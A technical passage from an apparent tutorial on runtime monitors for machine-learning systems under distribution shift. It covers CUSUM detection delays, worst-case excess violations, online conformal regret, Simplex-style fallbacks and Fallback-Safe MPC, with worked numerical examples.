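E[V] = p1 × (E[N] + d),

where N is the exposure with immediate labels. The added cost is p1 × d, however good the monitor is. In Example A, a delay of 100 steps adds 39 violations to the 18 in the table. If a lender with the same violation rates makes 100 decisions a day and learns the outcomes after 90 days, the wait adds about 3,500. When labels arrive in batches, the alarm also has to wait for the end of a batch, which adds up to 49 steps for batches of 50.

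A weak signal available immediately can therefore be better than exact labels that arrive late. With a label delay of 100 steps in Example A, a CUSUM monitor of violations leaves about 147 exposed steps. A label-free signal is faster if its KL divergence exceeds 13.8/147, or about 0.094 per step, which corresponds to a mean shift of 0.43 standard deviations for a normally distributed signal. The signal must also move when the violation rate rises, which does not happen in the competitor example.

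### Signals that move before a violation

Example B needs a signal that is tied to collisions but is much more common. Suppose that under normal conditions the aircraft comes within a warning distance of another aircraft on one step in 1,000, and that one in 1,000 of these near misses becomes a collision, whatever the conditions. The nominal collision rate is then one in a million. Because the fraction of near misses that become collisions is fixed, p1 can reach 0.001 only if every step is a near miss.

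A monitor that raises its alarm after two near misses in a row has an ARL of 1,001,000. After such a change, it raises the alarm on the second exposed step, so the expected number of violations is 0.002, compared with 1 for the monitor that waits for a collision. A near miss provides as much evidence here as a collision does in the previous calculation, but 999 out of 1,000 near misses do no harm.

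Lin and colleagues use a related signal: their monitor predicts a vehicle's path over the next few steps, computes the safety margin along it, and raises an alarm if that path includes a violation. In their experiments with a pole on a cart, this margin tracked the controller's actual performance much better than a measure of how unusual the trajectories were. However, they assume that the monitor knows the map, the vehicle's state and the positions of obstacles without error, which may not hold if a camera lens is clouded.

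The near-miss monitor depends on the ratio of collisions to near misses. If the brakes wear out or the road is wet, a larger share of near misses could become collisions without near misses becoming more frequent. The monitor would miss this change, just as the input monitor missed the competitor. As in the stress tests for p1, confirming a ratio of at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 near misses without a collision. Collecting that many in normal operation would take about three million steps, so most would have to come from simulation, including simulations with worn brakes and wet roads.

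## Combining delay and harm to find the costliest shift

Larger shifts cause more violations per step but trigger the alarm sooner, while a small shift can go undetected for thousands of steps. To summarize the loss before the alarm in one number, an engineer has to find the shift that maximizes harm per step times the number of steps before the alarm.

### Smaller shifts cost more

In Example A, a small shift m in the mean score raises the violation rate by about 0.175m, where 0.175 is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. The KL divergence is m²/2, so with an ARL of a million, the delay ln(ARL)/KL is 27.6/m² exposed steps. Halving the shift halves the harm per step but quadruples the delay, so the total harm doubles.

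| Shift m | Rise in violation rate | Exposed steps | Excess violations | Excess violations, level tuned to the ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.664 | 7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 28 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 110 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.0187 | 2,760 | 52 | 28 |

The third and fourth columns use an alarm level of 13.8, which guarantees an ARL of at least a million for any shift. This level is much too strict for small shifts. At m = 0.1, the true ARL is about 220 million by Siegmund's approximation. The last column uses the lower level that gives an ARL of a million, which nearly halves the loss from the smallest shift. The rest of this section keeps 13.8 because its guarantee is proven and needs no simulation.

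The table also assumes that CUSUM is tuned to the shift that occurs, which an engineer can't know in advance. One solution is to run seven CUSUMs side by side, tuned to shifts of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on down to 0.03. To keep the combined ARL at a million, each needs a level higher by ln 7, or 1.9. A shift between two of the tuned sizes takes at most an eighth longer to detect than it would with a perfectly tuned CUSUM. The higher level and the imperfect tuning together lengthen the delays in the table by at most about 28%.

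### The costliest shift in a finite mission

The table suggests that the cost grows without limit as the shift shrinks. In a mission of T steps it can't, because the exposure ends with the mission. For a change at the first step, the worst case follows from these steps:

1. The exposure is at most 27.6/m² or T, whichever is smaller.
2. If m is below √(27.6/T), the mission ends first. The excess is about 0.175 × m × T, which rises with m.
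3. If m is above √(27.6/T), the alarm comes first. The excess is about 4.85/m, which falls as m rises.
4. The peak is where the two meet, at m = √(27.6/T), and the excess there is about 0.92 × √T.

Over a mission of 10,000 steps, a shift of m = 0.053 causes the most excess violations. It raises the violation rate from 10% to 10.95%, and the monitor detects it, on average, just as the mission ends. This adds about 95 violations to the 1,000 that the nominal rate allows. A shift of m = 0.05 adds about 91, so the exact size of the shift matters little near the peak. The estimate of 95 is somewhat pessimistic because alarm times vary. Some alarms come early, while a late alarm adds no further violations once the mission has ended. Allowing for this variation brings the figure closer to 80.

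The next table sets the ARL to 100 times the mission length, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 1%.

| Mission length | Costliest shift | Excess violations | Nominal violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.43 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.053 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.0061 | 1,070 | 100,000 |

The excess violations grow roughly with the square root of the mission length, while the nominal violations grow in proportion to the length. An undetected shift can therefore nearly double the violations in a short mission, but it adds about 1% in a mission of a million steps.

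The square root applies to any kind of shift, not only shifts in the mean. A shift that stays undetected for 10,000 steps has a KL divergence of at most about 13.8/10,000 per step. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence of the violations is no larger, so an event with a nominal rate of 0.1 can rise to a rate of at most 0.116. That allows at most about 160 excess violations over the mission. The worst case is a shift that changes only how often violations occur, because nothing else in the signal then helps the monitor. As before, this assumes that the monitor's signal is tied to the violations and that its CUSUM is tuned to the change.

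A weaker delay guarantee changes which shift does the most harm. The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers a monitor that knows neither distribution. With their reference set of 1,000 scores and a change at the first step, the theorem's bound on the delay exceeds 10,000 steps for every shift in Example A up to about 1.05. The proven worst case is a shift of about 1.05 that lasts the whole mission and causes about 3,100 excess violations. Their monitor was much faster than the bound in tests, but an engineer who can use only proven delays has to plan for that worst case.

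### Why the two maxima should not be multiplied

Suppose an engineer knows only that the shift in Example A lies between 0.1 and 2. The longest delay in that range is 2,760 steps and the largest rise in the violation rate is 0.664, so their product, about 1,830, is a valid upper bound on excess violations. But this bound is 35 times the true worst case of 52, because the longest delay comes from a small shift and the largest rise comes from a large one, and no shift in the range produces both.

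To avoid this waste, multiply first and take the maximum afterwards:

1. Describe the possible shifts by a parameter, such as m, and divide its range into narrow intervals.
2. For each interval, take the largest harm per step, which is at its upper end, and the longest delay, which is at its lower end. Cap the delay at the mission length.
3. Multiply the two.
4. Report the largest product over all intervals.

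The result covers every shift in the range, including those between grid points. In Example A, with a mission of 10,000 steps and intervals of width 0.001, the largest product is 96 and comes from the interval between 0.053 and 0.054. This is about one violation above the exact peak. If the shifts differ in kind as well as size, the engineer repeats the calculation for each kind and keeps the largest result.

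The two maxima are still useful when the engineer can't link harm to delay. This happens when the limit on p1 comes from stress tests and the delay bound comes from a signal whose connection to the violations nobody has measured.

### When one violation is fatal

The same search changes the assessment of the near-miss monitor for Example B, which raises its alarm after two near misses in a row. The previous section considered only the most severe change, which is the first row of the table. Milder changes are much more dangerous over a mission of 10,000 steps:

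| Near misses per 1,000 steps | Average exposed steps | Expected collisions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 110 | 0.011 |
| 11 | 5,800 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 9,600 | 0.029 |
| 1 (no change) | 9,950 | 0.010 |

The worst change is an elevenfold rise in near misses. Two near misses in a row are still rare at that rate, so the alarm often comes late or not at all. The chance of a collision can then be as high as 6.4%, compared with 1% without a change.

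With the alarm level at 13.8, a CUSUM that counts near misses and is tuned to a threefold rise halves the worst-case expected collisions, to at most 0.031. That worst case is a rise to about 3.1 near misses per 1,000 steps. The CUSUM is slower for the most severe change because it needs 13 near misses to raise an alarm, so expected collisions there are 0.013 instead of 0.002.

### Cumulative coverage regret

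Researchers in conformal prediction study the total loss over a mission directly, including the loss after the alarm. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, by Jiadong Liang, Zhimei Ren and Yuxin Chen, uses cumulative regret. At each step, the prediction set has some probability of containing the true value, given all past data. Cumulative regret is the sum, over all steps, of the expected absolute difference between this probability and the target.

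They use this measure because a long-run average can hide serious failures. For example, a method could ignore the data and report an empty set with probability α and the set of all possible values otherwise. Its long-run coverage would be exactly 1 − α, but every prediction would be useless, and the regret would be at least α times the number of steps. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the regret is 1,800, because coverage differs from the 0.9 target by 0.9 on a tenth of the steps and by 0.1 on the rest.

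Their algorithm, DriftOCP, sets its threshold from recent scores and starts again after an alarm:

1. Divide time into rounds of 3, 9, 27 steps and so on, each three times as long as the one before.
2. During a round, keep the threshold fixed at the value that would have given the right share of violations in the previous round.
3. After each step, look at every block of steps that ends now and began in this round. Compare the number of violations in the block with the expected number, and divide the difference by the square root of the block's length.
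4. If the result exceeds an alarm level for any block, start again with a round of 3 steps and keep the old threshold for that round.

The algorithm checks every block, so it can find drifts that cancel out over the whole round. It doesn't need to know how many changes will come, how large they will be or how long the mission will last.

In their experiments, Liang and colleagues set the alarm level to 4. Twenty violations in a row are then enough for an alarm, while the shift of 1 in Example A takes about 190 steps to detect, compared with 47 for a CUSUM that uses only violations. If no alarm sounds, any block of 1,000 steps within a round contains at most 226 violations. In general, a block of n steps without an alarm has at most 4√n more violations than expected.

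The regret bounds depend on the number of abrupt changes in the data, N, and the total drift, D. The total drift is the sum of the KS distances between the score distributions of consecutive steps.

| Type of change | Order of the smallest possible worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Up to N abrupt changes | √((N + 1)T) |
| Smooth drift of total size D | √T + D^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |

DriftOCP reaches both rates up to logarithmic factors, and Liang and colleagues prove that no method based on past scores can do better in the worst case. In the proof's hardest case for abrupt changes, the scores switch between two distributions that differ by about √((N + 1)/(4T)), which is too little to tell them apart before the next change. The shift that does the most total harm in Example A, √(27.6/T), shrinks with the mission length in the same way.

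These results show how the regret grows but give little information about its size in a given mission. For one change, a 90% target and 10,000 steps, the proof's lower bound on the regret is about 1. The upper bound requires an alarm level that is at least 28 and rises with time. At those levels the algorithm can't raise an alarm in the first 10,000 steps, even if every prediction misses. It still adapts, but only because each new round takes its threshold from the previous one.

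The experiments, which use the lower alarm level, are a better guide to practice. Over 10,000 steps, Liang and colleagues compared DriftOCP with the self-correcting threshold from the first section under abrupt jumps in noise, a steadily drifting mean, slowly growing noise and no change. With a large step size, the self-correcting threshold followed changes quickly but swung widely even when nothing changed. With a small step size, it was stable but lagged after changes, most clearly after the jumps in noise. The best step size was different in each setting. DriftOCP kept the regret under control in all four settings and came close to the self-correcting threshold with the best step size chosen in hindsight.

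### What the regret counts besides exposed steps

Excess violations never exceed the regret, so an upper bound on the regret also bounds the expected excess violations over the whole mission. This bound can be loose because the regret includes three other terms.

If the mean score in Example A falls by 1, the violation rate drops to 0.011, and the regret grows by 0.089 per step even though the system has become safer. This over-coverage makes the intervals wider than necessary, which matters for a demand forecast but not for a safety claim.

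Regret accumulates even when nothing changes, because a threshold estimated from few scores is never exactly right. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) uses a known bound on this error for split conformal prediction that starts with no calibration data and learns from each new score. Summed over 10,000 steps, the bound is about 109. A normal approximation for a 90% target gives about 48, which is half the excess from the costliest shift. Most of this regret isn't a safety loss, because thresholds that are too high largely offset those that are too low.

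After each alarm, the system has to learn a new threshold. DriftOCP calibrates its second round on three scores. If the threshold is the largest of the three, a new score exceeds it one time in four, so the nine steps of that round have about 1.4 excess violations. These violations occur after the alarm, so the product of delay and harm does not include them.

Gui and colleagues also explain why demanding an exact long-run violation rate makes individual steps worse. Even with a perfect threshold, the number of violations in 10,000 steps varies around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must keep the number closer to 1,000 than that for every data sequence has to deliberately make some intervals too wide or too narrow.

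In their theorem, the method must keep the share of violations after T steps within a constant times T^(−β) of the target, whatever the data. For β up to 1/2, the smallest achievable regret on unchanging data still grows as √T, the same as without the requirement. For larger β, it grows as T^β. The self-correcting threshold with a fixed step satisfies the strictest requirement, β = 1, so its regret grows in proportion to T even if the data never change. To reach the best rate, Gui and colleagues follow split conformal prediction and override it only when the number of violations would otherwise leave the allowed range. An engineer can therefore add a long-run guarantee without making regret grow faster on unchanging data, as long as the guarantee allows the number of violations to deviate from its target by order √T.

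### Gradual drift

A sensor that wears out shifts the scores a little further at every step. Suppose the mean score in Example A rises by c per step from the onset. After n steps, the evidence is about c²n³/6, so it reaches the alarm threshold of 13.8 after roughly (6 × 13.8/c²)^(1/3) steps.

| Rise in the mean per step | Steps to the alarm | Mean at the alarm | Excess violations |
|---|---|---|---|
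| 0.001 | 436 | 0.44 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 2,020 | 0.20 | 39 |
| 0.00001 | 9,390 | 0.09 | 81 |

A drift ten times slower adds about twice as many violations. In a mission of 10,000 steps, the most harmful steady drift is about 0.000009 per step and adds 83 violations, slightly fewer than the most harmful abrupt shift.

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) uses a growth function to describe how evidence accumulates after the onset of a change that continues to evolve. The detection delay is roughly the time this function takes to reach the alarm level. In the paper's example of an exponentially growing mean, the delay grows only logarithmically with the alarm level.

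The formula E[V] = p1 × E[N] also does not hold under gradual drift, because the violation rate keeps rising. Calculating violations at the average delay underestimates the expected total, since late alarms add more violations than early ones prevent. The alarm times in the table vary so little that the error is under 2%, but it grows when the delay is more variable.

Slow drift is a particular problem for monitors that update their model of normal data. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) explains that such a monitor can gradually adjust to the start of the transition, lose its original model, and then detect the change late or not at all. The paper adds that assuming an abrupt change as the worst case can also lengthen the delay, and that a model that allows for gradual change is less prone to these problems. An engineer can also keep a fixed reference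 set from before the launch, as Liu and colleagues do.

A drift that continues through several recalibrations does more harm than any single shift. With a total drift D of 1 over T = 10,000 steps, D^(1/3) × T^(2/3) is 464, compared with 100 for √T. The hardest drift in the proof by Liang and colleagues consists of about 21 blocks of some 460 steps, rather than a steady slope. Each block follows one of two distributions, chosen at random, which are so similar that they can't be distinguished before the next block starts.

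### Repeated changes

Suppose that the data change N times at equal intervals, and that the system recalibrates after each alarm without further loss. Each change can then be treated as a separate short mission, whose worst-case loss grows with the square root of the time until the next change. In Example A, four changes with 2,500 steps after each cause at most about 49 excess violations apiece, or 197 in total. A single change followed by 10,000 steps causes at most 95, so four times as many changes roughly double the worst-case loss. The regret bound contains the factor √(N + 1) for the same reason.

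The same growth appears in bandit problems, where a system repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, prove that when rewards change N times, the worst-case loss of reward for any method is at least of order √(NT). The bound holds even for a method that knows when each change happens, so relearning alone can cause a loss this large. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) proves an upper bound for a related problem, with the same square-root growth up to a logarithmic factor.

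Huang and colleagues combine any standard learning method with any suitable change detector and restart the learning after each alarm. Their upper bound on the loss has separate terms for false alarms, detection delay, relearning and forced exploration. Forced exploration means trying every option at regular intervals, even those that look bad, because the system could otherwise miss an improvement in an option it no longer uses. The random labelling of cases in the previous section has the same purpose and a similar drawback.

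Their detector has to meet a latency requirement, because an average delay doesn't ensure that the alarm comes before the next change. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) presents two tests designed to meet this requirement without prior knowledge of the distributions. The upper bound also requires the changes to be far enough apart to detect each one with high probability. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, the method still worked well when this condition failed, because it usually caught a later change after missing an earlier one.

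Intermittent faults are harder to detect. Suppose a loose cable in Example A raises the mean score by 1 for five steps out of every 100. CUSUM gains about 2.5 units of evidence during each fault and loses them during the normal steps that follow. It usually raises no alarm in 10,000 steps, although the faults cause about 145 excess violations, more than any permanent shift causes before its alarm. The delay bound of 28 steps for a shift of 1 doesn't apply, because it assumes that the change lasts until the alarm.

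A CUSUM tuned to a mixture in which 5% of steps come from the shifted distribution mostly solves this problem. The KL divergence of that mixture is 0.0019 per step, so detection takes about 7,100 steps, during which about 100 excess violations occur. An engineer who expects intermittent faults should therefore include them in the search for the maximum as a separate kind of shift, with their own harm per step and delay.

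## Adding a fallback that can still recover

An alarm ends the exposure but does not undo its effects. The demand forecaster in Example A can widen its intervals after an alarm and continue, because past misses do not make the next forecast harder. But a vehicle that has driven towards an obstacle for 30 steps before the alarm may be too close to stop, in which case no fallback can help.

### What the fallback must promise

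Many systems with a fallback use the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, which may contain a neural network, normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects that safety is at risk. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces the design to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan.

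The verified controller can't rescue the system from every state. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback, starting there, keeps the system safe from then on. If a car's fallback is to brake, its state is recoverable as long as the nearest obstacle is further away than the braking distance. For the alarm to help, the fallback must meet these conditions:

- It works from the state that the system is in when the alarm comes, which may be far from normal.
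- It does not rely on whatever has just failed.
- Switching to it takes a known time.

In Tsai and Hariri's driving simulations, the fallback sometimes took over in a state too difficult for it to recover from. They gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area, and ran each method 108 times. A Simplex monitor that watched only for driving hazards completed 44% of missions, the same as no monitor. Their own monitor, which also predicts whether the car can still finish its mission, completed 73%. In all 30 runs that failed with their monitor, the fallback had activated but could not save the mission. Nine of those runs involved a late or missing detection, and 21 involved dense traffic. Better detection alone would not have fixed most of these failures, because the fallback only kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

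Acting earlier made the same fallback more effective. When the monitor predicted one or two steps ahead, the car completed 52% to 54% of missions and used the fallback about 15 to 17 times per run. When the monitor predicted four steps ahead, the car completed 72% and used the fallback about five times per run.

A fallback must not rely on what has failed, which rules out some obvious choices. A slower driving mode still lacks a clear view if it uses the same clouded camera. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that update themselves, point out that restoring an earlier control policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. They also recommend checking detection errors, response delays and recovery together whenever engineers change the policy, the monitor or the backup controller. A new policy that drives faster, for example,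 can make an unchanged fallback inadequate.

Switching time includes everything between the alarm and the moment the fallback takes effect, such as the response time of the brakes. A human driver who has been reading may need many seconds to take over, and an engineer can count the driver as a fallback only if that time has a known upper limit.

### How many bad steps a system can absorb

A failed assumption is different from a failed safety property. Suppose a planner assumes that the distance to an obstacle lies within a prediction interval. Each step where the true distance is outside the interval is a violation in the sense used so far. The safety property is that the vehicle does not hit the obstacle, and it may still hold after several violations in a row. In Example B, the violation is the collision itself, so there is no chance to recover after a violation.

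Suppose that a system can absorb d bad steps. This means that from any state it visits in normal operation, d steps of the worst behaviour that the fault can cause still leave it in a recoverable state. Let s be the switching time in steps. The bound then follows directly:

1. The system behaves badly on at most the N exposed steps and the s switching steps.
2. If N + s is at most d, the state is still recoverable when the fallback takes over.
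3. Harm therefore requires N + s to exceed d.

P(harm) ≤ P(N + s > d).

The bound does not use the post-change rate p1, so it holds however badly the model performs after a change.

A fallback that can still recover needs a limit on how long the exposure can last, so the right delay measure is latency. If the exposure N exceeds d − s steps with probability at most δ, the probability of harm is at most δ. The average delay gives a much weaker guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the probability of harm is at most E[N]/(d − s + 1), and this bound is always at least 1/(d − s + 1) because N is at least 1. For d = 6 and an instant switch (s = 0), the bound is 14% even for a perfect monitor.

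The margin has to be there before the change, because nobody knows when the change will come. For example, a car that keeps enough distance only on average is unprotected whenever it follows too closely.

### A vehicle with six metres to spare

A vehicle that travels at 10 m/s and makes ten decisions a second covers one metre per step. If its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs 10 m to stop. If it always keeps 16 m clear ahead, it has 6 m to spare and can wait six steps, or 0.6 seconds, before braking. If the brakes take two steps to respond, four steps are left for detection.

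The monitors for Example A are too slow for this. With a mean shift of 1, CUSUM with an average run length of at least a million steps (about 28 hours of driving) had an average exposure of 28 steps. Accepting a false alarm every two minutes or so reduces the exposure to 11 steps. At the stricter setting, CUSUM takes about seven steps to detect even a shift of 2. The only monitor with an average below six steps raises its alarm at the first violation, after 2.6 steps on average. But it would stop the vehicle about once a second when nothing is wrong, and after a change it would still take more than six steps 5% of the time.

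Slowing down helps a lot because it shortens both the braking distance and the distance covered on each step. The table keeps the 16 m of clear road and assumes an instant switch. The fourth column gives the smallest mean shift that CUSUM detects in time with 99% probability when it is tuned to that shift and its alarm level is 13.8.

| Speed | Braking distance | Steps it can absorb | Smallest shift detected in time | Violation rate at that shift |
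|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 6 | 3.3 | 98% |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 27 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 78 | 0.91 | 36% |

At 10 m/s, CUSUM reliably protects the vehicle only against changes that make almost every interval miss. The shift in the fourth column is about 8.07 divided by the square root of the number of steps, so halving the shift takes four times as many steps.

The bound that treats every exposed step as bad overstates the danger of smaller shifts, because some of those steps still give a correct reading. If one correct reading is enough to make the vehicle brake, a collision at 10 m/s requires seven misses in a row. For a shift of 1, the chance of this is about 0.13% per obstacle if the steps are independent. They often are not, because a smear on the lens can hide the same obstacle in every image. In that case the bound is safer to use.

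### Fallback-Safe MPC

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines a monitor, a fallback and a guarantee for the whole run. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. The method is for robots that depend on a neural network to estimate part of their state, such as position, but have simpler sensors that reliably measure the rest, such as speed.

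The fallback must end in a *recovery set*, a set of safe states that the robot can stay in using only the reliable sensors. A drone that has landed in a field, for example, no longer needs to see obstacles. The engineer also chooses a limit on the network's estimation error and treats any larger error as a perception fault. Loosening the limit makes the robot use the fallback less often but move more cautiously all the time.

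At each step, the controller works as follows:

1. Check the monitor before using the new estimate. If there is an alarm, skip to step 4.
2. Make a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan may use only the reliable sensors, and it must reach the recovery set for every disturbance and every estimation error within their limits.
3. Require both plans to start with the same action, and carry out that action.
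4. After an alarm, carry out the rest of the fallback plan from the previous step, then stay in the recovery set.

Because the normal and fallback plans share their first action, a fallback is always ready. Even if the plans differ later, the robot has so far done only what the fallback plan also required.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if a plan exists at the start and the estimates are reliable on every step before the alarm, the robot meets all its safety constraints throughout. The guarantee therefore requires the alarm to come no later than the first perception fault. An alarm on the same step as the fault is early enough, because the check comes before the action.

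#### Calibrating the monitor

The monitor uses an anomaly score, which is any number that tends to rise when the network becomes unreliable. Sinha and colleagues convert the score into an alarm rule with conformal prediction:

1. Record independent runs in which the robot's true state is known.
2. Stop each run at its first perception fault and save the anomaly score from that step. Ignore runs without a fault. Let A be the set of saved scores.
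3. In operation, compare each new score with A. Count the scores in A that are higher, add 1, and divide by the size of A plus 1. (A random number breaks ties.)
4. Raise an alarm if the result is at most 1 − δ.

For example, suppose A contains 33 scores and the total permitted risk of a miss is 10%. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current score is at least the third lowest score in A. A new fault's score, if drawn from the same distribution, is equally likely to take any of 34 ranks. The monitor misses the fault only if its score ranks in the lowest three, which has probability 3/34, or 8.8%.

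Dependence between scores within a run does not invalidate the rule. The rule misses a fault only if it raises no alarm at any step up to and including the first fault, so the probability of a miss is at most the probability of no alarm at the step where the first fault occurs. Each independent run contributes one such step, so the usual conformal argument about ranks applies.

The resulting guarantee is

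P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV,

where |A| is the number of saved scores. TV is the total variation between the first faults in calibration and those in operation, counting the true state, the estimate and the score together. It is zero if the environments have the same distribution in both cases and if the engineers collected the calibration runs with the same controller, using the true state to trigger the fallback.

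One step of the published proof needs repair. It assumes that in runs with no alarm before the first fault, scores on the fault step follow the calibration distribution. This may not hold, because runs without an earlier alarm tend to have lower scores. The safety guarantee can still be proved by comparing each run with the one that would have happened had the monitor stayed off until the first fault. The two runs are identical until the alarm, so every fault missed in the real run is also missed on the fault step of the comparison run, whose scores do follow the calibration distribution.

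The guarantee covers the kinds of failure present in the calibration runs. Sinha and colleagues have in mind an operator who knows conditions will differ, for instance when an aircraft trained on American runways moves to Europe, and who can run some trials there first. They acknowledge that the TV term has no tight bound without further assumptions, so an unforeseen type of failure could remove the guarantee entirely.

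The total permitted risk, δ', also determines how many faults the engineers must record. The rule can do better than a permanent alarm only if the number of recorded faults, |A|, is greater than 1/δ' − 1. A risk of 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults, and a risk of one in 10,000 requires at least 10,000. This makes the method hard to use at the stakes of Example B unless a simulator can produce realistic faults.

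#### Experiments with a drone and a taxiing aircraft

The drone simulations assume a perfect monitor, so they test only the planning. The drone always senses its tilt and velocity, but needs a camera to find its position. When the camera fails, the position estimate becomes a random number. In one scenario, the drone is landing, and its fallback is to abort and fly away. The drone crashed under a standard robust controller that did not account for camera failure, but flew away safely under Fallback-Safe MPC.

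In another scenario, the drone has to cross a road where it must not land. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan that could reach the far side. A controller that started looking for a fallback only after the failure came down on the road. The alarm was perfect in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the drone flew before the alarm.

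The aircraft experiment uses the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft taxis along a runway at about 5 m/s, makes one decision per second, and must stay within 6 m of the centre line. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimates the aircraft's position and heading, with permitted errors of 1.3 m and 7 degrees. The fallback is to brake to a stop. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore normal images.

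Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. One run in three had a problem such as darkness, rain, snow or motion blur, which began after 13 to 19 seconds and built up over five seconds. The share of missed faults stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting. The fallback activated without a perception fault in close to zero percent of runs, even with a permitted risk of only 5%. With a permitted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

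Over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended off the runway. The other stops, up to one in five, were unnecessary, though there had usually been a real perception fault. The monitor detects a failed assumption, and the aircraft can sometimes stay on the runway despite it. The framework has no way to return to normal operation, so every unnecessary stop ends the run.

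The test runs came from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the results confirm the guarantee for a TV of zero. They do not show how the monitor would handle a type of weather missing from the 100 calibration runs. The guarantee is also conservative here. If faults occur only in the third of runs with bad conditions, a 10% limit on missed faults limits the chance of an undetected fault to about 3.3% per run.

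### Checking each step or accumulating evidence

Unlike CUSUM, Sinha and colleagues' monitor checks each step separately, because their planner makes no allowance for bad estimates. Checking steps separately works in the taxiing experiment because heavy rain or darkness makes even a single image look very different from the training images.

The fallback would not work for the smaller shifts in Example A. Suppose the score is the anomaly signal and a fault raises its mean by 1 standard deviation. To miss at most 10% of faults, the monitor has to raise an alarm at any score above −0.28, which includes 61% of normal scores. A check on single steps, with one false alarm per million steps and a 1% chance of a miss, requires a shift of about 7.1 standard deviations. If the system can tolerate a delay of six steps, CUSUM requires a shift of 3.3 standard deviations, and with 66 steps it requires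 1.

An engineer who expects small shifts could therefore keep the planning method but switch to a slower monitor. The planner would then have to keep the recovery set within reach even after d steps in which estimation errors could exceed the limit by any amount. A drone whose position estimate has become random can move a long way in d steps, so it would have to fly more slowly or keep larger distances even during normal operation.

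The two kinds of monitor also control different errors. CUSUM's alarm level limits false alarms, while Sinha and colleagues limit misses and measure the resulting false alarms. Zhou and colleagues describe another conformal detector, SAFE, which limits false alarms on successful robot runs but doesn't guarantee that it will detect failures or that intervening is safe. A fallback that must start in time needs a limit on misses, and setting that limit requires examples of faults or a model of what they look like.

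### Limiting the drift without detecting a change

Some systems do not need to detect the change. In *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, Lu and Mo (2022) pair a data-trained controller that may be unstable, meaning that it could drive the system further and further from its target, with a fallback controller known to be stable. At each step, the system calculates what both controllers would do. If the two actions differ by at least a limit M, the fallback takes over for a fixed number of steps.

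This rule bounds the drift because the applied action never differs from the fallback's by more than M. The system therefore behaves as if the stable fallback were always in control, with an extra disturbance of limited size. For a linear system with random noise, Lu and Mo prove a bound on the average squared distance from the target, and the bound does not depend on the learned controller.

Suppose a system has a single variable, its deviation from the target shrinks by 10% per step under the fallback, each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and M is 1. Lu and Mo's bound then limits the typical (root-mean-square) deviation to 20. A direct calculation gives a tighter limit of 12.3, of which 10 comes from the learned controller's extra actions and 2.3 from the noise. Without the switch to the fallback, a learned controller that makes deviations grow by 1% per step would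 multiply them by about 21,000 in 1,000 steps. Setting M to 0.1 lowers the directly calculated limit to 3.3, but ordinary noise then triggers the fallback much of the time.

Lu and Mo tested the rule on a simplified model of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, with eight state variables and four controls. The plant is stable without control, so the fallback was to apply none. With M = 1 and ten steps of fallback after each switch, the rule stopped the exponential growth that an unstable learned controller caused. They also ran the rule with the best possible controller, where switching can only hurt performance. As M increased, the extra cost fell faster than exponentially, as their theory predicts for normally distributed noise.

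The bound applies to the average deviation at each step, so it does not limit the chance that the system ever leaves a safe region during a long mission. It also requires the fallback to be stable for the system as it is now. It therefore covers a shift that affects only the learned controller's quality, but may not cover a worn valve that changes how the plant responds.

A delay budget is possible even when the system gets steadily worse before the alarm. Fu, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection*, study controllers that an attacker can take over and a restart can clean. They track the system's state with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. Under normal control, the function shrinks at a rate of at least λ. During an attack or a restart, it grows at a rate of at most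 λ_a, apart from a bounded contribution from disturbances.

If every attack succeeds after the same working time t_a, the state stays bounded on average as long as the detection time is below

(λ/λ_a) × t_a − t_r − t_c,

where t_r is the time for a restart and t_c is the time to authenticate the restarted controller. In other words, the system has to recover more during normal work than it loses in the rest of the cycle. Suppose both rates are 0.1 per second, attacks succeed after 60 seconds, a restart takes five seconds and authentication takes one. Detection may then take up to 54 seconds.

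Near that limit, the system spends about 60 seconds of each cycle without proper control, and the Lyapunov function can grow by a factor of about 400. If the function is a squared distance, the distance grows about 20-fold. The state still returns on average, but the vehicle with 6 m to spare would have crashed in the first cycle. A delay budget for safety therefore has to be based on the largest excursion, not on whether the state eventually returns.

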